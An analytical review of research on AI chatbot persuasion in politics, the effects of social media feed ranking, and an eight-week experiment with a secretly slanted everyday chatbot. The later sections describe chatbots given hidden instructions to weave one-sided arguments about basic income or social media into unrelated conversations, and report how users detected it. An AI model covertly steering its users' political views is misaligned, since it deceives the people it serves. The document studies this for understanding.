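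The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, which is nearly seven false claims compared with about one in the average condition.

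### Voters in three countries

Voters often have firmer views of candidates than of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,300 Americans took part, according to Science in Poland.

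The American effects were small. People who talked to the chatbot for Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to the one for Donald Trump, and the equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. One likely reason for the contrast is that few Americans still had much to learn about Trump and Harris.

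These differences combine the effects of both chatbots, because the comparison group talked to one that argued for the opponent. In Canada, support for Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for him, well below the 8.4-point difference between the groups. In the United States, each chatbot also made its own candidate's supporters two to three points more likely to say they would vote, and did not discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The effect was tiny among people who had already said they were certain to vote.

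As in the British experiments, facts made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, support for Poilievre rose by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. On the scale of preference between candidates, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, Science in Poland reports. The results for stated votes were less consistent, since the instructions made no reliable difference to support for Carney or either Polish candidate.

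Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on both research projects, describes AI as persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so. That description fits the American results. Whole electorates do not hold these conversations, though if they did, a difference of 8 or 9 points would decide many elections.

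### Chatbots against champion debaters

These experiments don't show whether a person could have been just as persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), the first attempt to pool the evidence, suggested that one could. It combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which could not be distinguished from zero. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point.

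A year later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reached a very different result. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random members of the public, who could earn a £10 bonus.

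| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | Instructions to give information | About 13 |

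Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. For the coaching, the researchers let them question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not reliably improve. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra 1.6 claims would have added only half a point, too little for this experiment to detect.

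Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. So the AI won because it could say far more in the same time, not because it had some special insight into people that champion debaters lacked.

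This also explains most of the conflict with the meta-analysis. Seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and in five of those the messages were under 200 words. A model that may write only as much as a person loses the advantage that the later experiment identified. The meta-analysis also covered older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, because its search ended in May 2025. The later researchers already knew from the 2025 experiments which instructions worked best. In the meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues found that conversation favoured the models once they controlled for topic and model, although twelve comparisons are too few to separate those factors reliably. Their average fairly summarises short messages by early models, but not what a current chatbot can do in conversation.

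Human persuaders also seem to benefit from making more claims, since the groups of humans who made more of them in the expert comparison persuaded more. The AI researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it was an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive, but this difference may not exist.

Because the attitudes people report on a form are easy to change, the researchers also tested whether people would donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, so the AI's effect was over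 three times as large. However, participants were deciding what to do with a £1 windfall while exchanging text messages with a stranger. Canvassers normally work face to face, and the experiment does not show how they would have done in person.

### Arguing back

People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against whatever the participant thought. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

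Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. People in his pilot studies said that a chatbot has no real opinions, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. But arguing back also protects people from persuasion, because it makes them think of reasons for their own view. His account gives no effect sizes, and the topic was when to exercise, which few people care deeply about. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a label saying "AI" will put users on their guard, though it doesn't show how well explicit warnings before a conversation work.

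It also complicates the explanation of why the AI beat the debaters. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants rated it as more human and may have argued back more for that reason. The slower pace could therefore have weakened the AI both by reducing the number of claims it made and by prompting more counterarguments. The number of claims is probably the main explanation, since it also accounts for differences among human persuaders, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

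### Whether a flood of facts is manipulation

Susser and colleagues defend a definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Under that definition, a chatbot that openly argues its case with true and relevant facts is not manipulating anyone. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If chatbots influence people mainly through evidence, and flattery and psychological tricks add little, that seems better than critics feared.

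Giving people reasons respects their judgement only if they can weigh those reasons. In the expert comparison, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. That is more than two a minute, too fast for anyone to check. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and left people feeling just as well informed.

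This does not prove that people were irrational. Someone who trusts a doctor will believe the doctor's false statements as readily as the true ones, and may be reasonable to do so. Whether people were irrational depends on why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible explanations, which they cannot distinguish with their data. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are ordinary ways of being convinced. The third comes closer to exploiting a weakness, because anyone can lengthen a list without improving the case.

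The AI's effect faded no faster than that of human persuaders, which is evidence against the third explanation. Psychologists generally find that opinions fade faster when people have not thought carefully about the arguments, so the effect should have faded faster if the AI had simply overwhelmed its listeners.

Influence becomes manipulative when the persuader hides something the listener needs to judge the facts, such as who chose them or what they leave out. The number of facts alone does not make it manipulative. An honest selection of true claims can still give a false picture, but listeners can at least allow for that if they know the chatbot is arguing for one side, which they can't do if they think they are asking a neutral assistant for information. Inaccurate claims are a different problem because they create false beliefs even when the persuasion is open and nobody intends to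 deceive. Listeners are poorly placed to catch them, so the remedy would have to come largely from making the system more accurate.

### What a paid conversation cannot show

All these experiments pay their participants. Outside a survey, people who do not want to discuss immigration with a chatbot will close the window, and the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 13 points, the average across the electorate would move by 0.13 points. The experiments measure very well how far a conversation moves the people who have it, but they cannot show how many voters would have one outside a survey.

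The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers argue that a change lasting for months is unlikely to come from participants just telling them what they wanted to hear. That is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it is unclear how much of the other 11 was politeness and how much was a real change of mind that wore off. Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it, but none of these experiments tested that.

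The comparison with a control group also addresses a narrower question than the public debate does. In real campaigns, a voter who does not talk to a chatbot may hear from a canvasser, a newspaper or a relative, and the rival campaign will have chatbots too. The effect of adding a chatbot therefore depends on what it replaces and who argues against it.

Finally, the models in these experiments argued because researchers told them to. The results show what a campaign or government could do with a chatbot if people agreed to talk to it, but not how far an ordinary assistant shifts its users' views while helping them with something else. Researchers tried to measure that kind of influence in an eight-week experiment with covertly slanted answers.

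## What field experiments on social media feeds show

Feeds allow a more natural test than paid conversations with a chatbot. Researchers can change which posts people see on a service they already use, let them scroll as usual, and compare them with users whose feeds stayed the same. Most of these experiments took place in the United States. Many measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party and its supporters than towards the other side. Survey respondents usually rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

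### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 presidential campaign, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics experiment on users who had agreed to take part. The best-known experiment, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to the science news service Scimex, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

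Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested concerns about echo chambers by ranking posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in users' feeds for three months. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The 23,377 participants completed surveys on eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The change had no measurable effect on any of them.

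Part of the reason may be that posts about politics made up only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, so there was little to remove. Most of the space that opened up went to sources with no clear political leaning rather than to sources from the other side. People also engaged more often with the like-minded posts that still reached them.

A third experiment removed posts that other users had reshared. This cut political news in the feed by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, Scimex reports. Participants knew less about the news as a result but were no less polarised.

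A finding of "no measurable effect" rules out only effects above a certain size. An analysis on the blog tecunningham (2023) puts that size at about 0.03 standard deviations for affective polarisation in all three Facebook experiments. Nyhan and colleagues claim only to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more across all eight of their outcomes. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those limits would be 0.75 points and 3 points.

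Meta's involvement made some readers suspicious. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the academics had the final say over the analysis and text and took no money from Meta, which had no power to block publication. The more serious criticism concerns Meta's changes to everyone else's feed.

### Emergency measures in the control group

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of viral content and tighten the moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they affected the control group's feed. The experiment had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of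 the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% once the emergency period began.

The fall began around 3 November, so it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the 24% applies to those days, then without the measures the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. If the measures were in force for all 91 days, the adjusted figure would be about 22%. The criticism therefore makes the finding on exposure smaller but does not reverse it. These estimates are rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the measures began or what each one did.

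The implication for attitudes is harder to quantify. Nyhan and colleagues assessed attitudes only after the election, when the measures were probably in force. Their null result therefore applies to a Facebook that had already been cleaned up, and the ordinary version might have had more effect. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raises the same objection to a newer study and adds that the study's definition of untrustworthy content covered only repeat offenders whom the detection system had caught.

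### What engagement ranking amplifies

Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who had simulated how a recommender might gain by shifting people's preferences, also helped audit a real feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets controls for whom people choose to follow, since a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect a preference for accounts that post them.

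The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets alone) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

The researchers also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. People slightly preferred the ranked selection for tweets in general, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological one for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Together, these results are some of the best evidence from a real product for the strong claim about persuasive architecture, because they suggest that ranking selected political material that held people's attention even though, on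 reflection, they did not want to see it. This evidence covers only political tweets, however, and people's stated preferences may not match what they actually want.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the same twenty or so tweets by what each user said they wanted. The re-sorted feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided.

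A later audit of X, formerly Twitter, had similar results. It covered 715 American users and found a stronger effect among Democrats (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). The feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' stated values, and the researchers suspect this is because people reply to posts they dislike (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). If so, users who reply to object may be shown more such posts, since the ranking rewards replies.

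### Moving hostile posts up or down

An audit shows what a feed selects, but not whether the selection has more than a momentary effect on users. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this on X during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an average feed.

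After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down in some people's feeds and adding them to others'. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that cutting exposure by 91% made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, while raising it by 23% made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling if the extension had hidden hostile posts, and 5 points more if it had added them, but neither group's emotions differed detectably in the survey at the end.

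The researchers equate these changes in warmth with about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. This comparison makes the changes sound large mainly because the national trend is slow, at well under one degree a year. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

This experiment shows that a feed's content can alter how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own ranking had done so, since the researchers chose which posts to move. They found no reliable change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, which they take as a sign that a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement. However, differences too small to detect among 1,256 people could still matter to a company.

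*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. For six months around the 2024 election, its extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people on desktop computers. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added reliable news, one replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both parties, and one recommended posts that broke political stereotypes.

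Averaged over the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Individually, only the alternative that also demoted insults and the one that added news had a reliable effect. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

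An effect of 0.027 is just below what the 2020 experiments could have detected, so "Facebook's feed does not affect polarisation" and "better feeds reduce polarisation" can describe nearly the same result. The six-month effect was also no bigger than the one-week effect in the earlier experiment. This gives no support to the idea that small changes steadily build up, although the two studies changed different things and the longer one did not change feeds on people's phones. Some caution is also needed because only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, and polarisation was one of ten planned outcomes, of which three showed an effect.

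### Switching the algorithm on and switching it off

The 2020 experiments removed ranking from the feeds of people who had used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both removing ranking and introducing it. X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and the experiment moved some of them to the ranked feed. It moved some of the ranked-feed users to the chronological feed, and everyone else kept the feed they had.

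| Outcome | Effect of switching on (standard deviations) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

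None of the effects of switching off can be distinguished from zero. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, switching off should have changed attitudes by about −0.12. With more than 3,700 people in that comparison, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a change of that size.

About 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The difference seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

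The content of the ranked feed fits this result. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in it than in the chronological feed, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which had participants spend a week on each kind of feed, also found that ranking reduced the amount of news, but suggested that the remaining news might be more moderate. These findings are compatible, since a feed can show more moderate news and more activists at once. The rightward tilt may have begun before Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found that ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries, using a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed.

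Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users unfamiliar accounts, and some users follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so those accounts still appear after the ranking is turned off. To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied roughly 24% of the posts for people who had switched to the ranked feed, compared with 15% for those who had stayed on the chronological one, a difference of 9 percentage points, or 60%. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not lower the conservative share, because people did not unfollow anyone.

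This could explain why removing a ranked feed has little effect on people who have used it for years. If so, a rule giving existing users a chronological option might change their attitudes much less than a different default would change those of new users.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Before adjustment, 11.7% of people who switched on the algorithm followed conservative accounts, against 8.0% of those who did not. In groups of fewer than 300, that is a difference of about ten people. Those who had picked the chronological feed before the experiment were also older and better educated than other users, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry. But because the study could not assign people's earlier feed settings, those who chose the chronological feed may have differed in ways that no survey recorded.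 They may, for example, have wanted more control, and might have reacted more strongly to losing it.

### Why the attitude results differ

The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off does not fully reconcile the results from X and Facebook. Switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation on X, so the lack of change in polarisation on Facebook needs no special explanation. The mechanism matters more for opinions about policies and events, which did change when X's algorithm was switched on.

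The size of the change to the feed matters too. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, whereas X's two feeds differed by only about three percentage points in the share of conservative posts. People may also hold feelings about the parties, formed over decades, more firmly than views on a recent criminal investigation. And X in 2023, with many activists' posts in its ranked feed, differed from Facebook in 2020, which was in the middle of an emergency clean-up.

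Changing how a feed is ranked reliably changes what people see and usually changes how much they use the service. Its effect on attitudes depends on the platform, the period, the direction of the change and the attitude measured. Where attitudes do shift, they shift by around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, or a couple of degrees on a 100-degree scale. A chatbot designed to persuade has a far larger effect in a nine-minute conversation, but people already look at their feeds every day.

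### What trials on individuals miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's unchanged. A participant whose feed became calmer still had friends with ordinary feeds and still read posts by people writing for the ordinary algorithm. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the supply for everyone. Comparing two groups of readers in a trial cannot detect this effect, because both draw on the same supply. Even the chronological feeds used as a baseline contain posts by people who have learned which posts the ranking promotes.

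In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate another collective effect by simulation. They fitted a model to five years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets, then changed the feed for every simulated user at once. In every month they simulated, a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different camps overlap more. Two measures aimed at users' behaviour, prebunking (countering misleading content before people meet it) and prompts to think about accuracy, left the separation between camps essentially unchanged. The model reproduced real month-to-month changes in engagement well (a correlation of 0.86) and changes in separation less well (0.61). It also takes what politicians and news outlets post as given, so it leaves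 out the process that Clementson describes.

The experiments also do not measure effects that take years to develop. The tecunningham analysis argues that the 2020 experiments reduced individuals' exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks, and that the combined effect of social media on a whole country over many years could be 10 or 20 times larger. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, at the limit of what those experiments could detect, would then become 0.3 to 0.6. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over the forty years to 2020, so a null result is compatible with social media having caused a sizeable part of the rise.

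The same analysis gives reasons to doubt that it did. American polarisation had already been rising for about twenty years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest in the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio carry a great deal of partisan material, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent increase. This evidence is about social media as a whole, so it is of little use for judging the effect of ranking in particular. Most of it also predates the years when ranked feeds became the normal way to use these services.

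## What happens when people use chatbots in their own way

For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, kept raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. This was too obvious to miss, but it showed how a company might try to steer millions of users by changing a chatbot's instructions. A company could do this less noticeably by having the chatbot favour some sources or arguments over others.

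Experiments with assigned conversations reveal little about the danger that a slanted chatbot will sway people who use it in their own way. They could overstate the danger, since users may seldom raise the slanted subject themselves. They could also understate it, since people may trust an assistant they know, and it can repeat its message for months. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and secretly slanted it, as described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

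### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Their service resembled ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, partly through paid tasks such as planning trips. Those who already used another chatbot could bring over a document describing their preferences.

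In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

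The chatbot had secret instructions to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or poverty, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and had to leave the subject out if no natural opening came up.

The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. AI companies also have some interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied the effects of basic income.

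| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rated as trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rated as biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

One conversation therefore moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect only just passed the researchers' test for statistical significance, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.07. The change in the hypothetical vote could be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed a detectable effect.

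### Why stealth achieved so little

To change someone's mind, a message has to reach them and then convince them. Velez and colleagues found that their chatbot struggled with both.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention, and basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. When it did come up, the chatbot often conceded its benefits before criticising it, and only 44% of the group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

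A lack of opportunities only partly explains this. The researchers counted about 18 conversations per participant in which the subject could have come up, and the chatbot raised it in 11% of them. A pushier chatbot could have delivered the message far more often, but with a greater risk of discovery.

Scarcity doesn't explain the whole gap. Being in the stealth group raised people's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the slant affected only the people who heard it, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The most likely reason is that the arguments were so short. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

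The researchers also compared people by how many openings for the argument their earlier conversations suggested they would provide. The top third heard the argument 1.87 times on average and the bottom third 0.78 times, yet the top third moved no further. This is weaker evidence against an effect of repetition than it seems, because the average effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations for each conversation containing the argument. One extra conversation should have added about that much, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

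Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas people in the stealth group might have last heard the argument weeks before the survey. Among the quarter who had a conversation with an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figure is only suggestive, but it fits the usual pattern of persuasion fading. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

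### A slanted answer to a question

A side experiment by the same researchers suggests a greater danger. In July 2026, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot was secretly instructed to stress the benefits of social media for mental health and not to mention the harms unless asked. The rest received a balanced account.

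The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the stealth effect in the main experiment. The effect fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, which cannot be distinguished from zero. The slanted version mainly changed beliefs about harm. Eight weeks later, people who had used it were still slightly less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

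Velez and colleagues regard this as closer to an overt test, because participants had to discuss an assigned topic. But the chatbot's slant was as secret as in the main experiment. The difference was that the whole conversation was about the topic, so the chatbot did not have to interrupt a request for something else. People who choose to ask a chatbot about a political issue are in much the same position, though they may know more about the issue than people paid to discuss it. The researchers had not registered this experiment in advance.

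### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to rate the chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. The researchers conclude that a company could lose customers by trying this.

The difference in ratings looks small, at 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although people who wanted to stop may have continued because they were paid to use it. The ratings show that some people sensed the slant, but they don't show that noticing it protected them.

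Training on human approval might discourage political lecturing, though. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to mention basic income, generated new replies to them under the overt instructions, and scored both sets with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. Where the overt reply raised basic income, the stealth reply scored higher 80% of the time. This counts against one version of the strong claim about persuasive architecture. Tuning a chatbot to please its users is unlikely to make it argue politics with them unprompted, so a company that wanted it to do so would have to work against that tuning.

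### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues say their experiment may have made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Most people have not taken sides on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the chatbot and added features that encouraged economic topics.

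Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand and knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material. People who already trusted the chatbot moved somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

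A company could also slant its chatbot's answers to the left or right across many topics. That would create far more opportunities to influence users, but it would also give outside auditors more chances to detect the slant, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Usage logs show how often people give a chatbot the chance to influence their politics. The most detailed logs cover Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

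| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| One week in September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% |
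| Election Day | About elections or voting | Over 5% |

The spring figure is much lower than September's 5.75%, mainly because it covers a narrower category. In the spring, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Free Systems also compared eight states that held primary elections in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%.

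At the September rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every twenty weeks. Real use is less even, because some people often bring up politics and others never do. Velez and colleagues point out that the people who bring it up are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change.

But conversations about elections were about ten times as common on Election Day as in September. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races, on ballot measures and in other obscure contests. Voters know least about such contests, and chatbots had more effect in the Canadian and Polish election experiments than in the American one, where the candidates were already familiar. One Californian told The Philadelphia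 Inquirer (2026) that he used Claude because he felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates in a single race. Others said that using AI this way let them vote with more confidence, though their confidence is not evidence that it helped them vote well.

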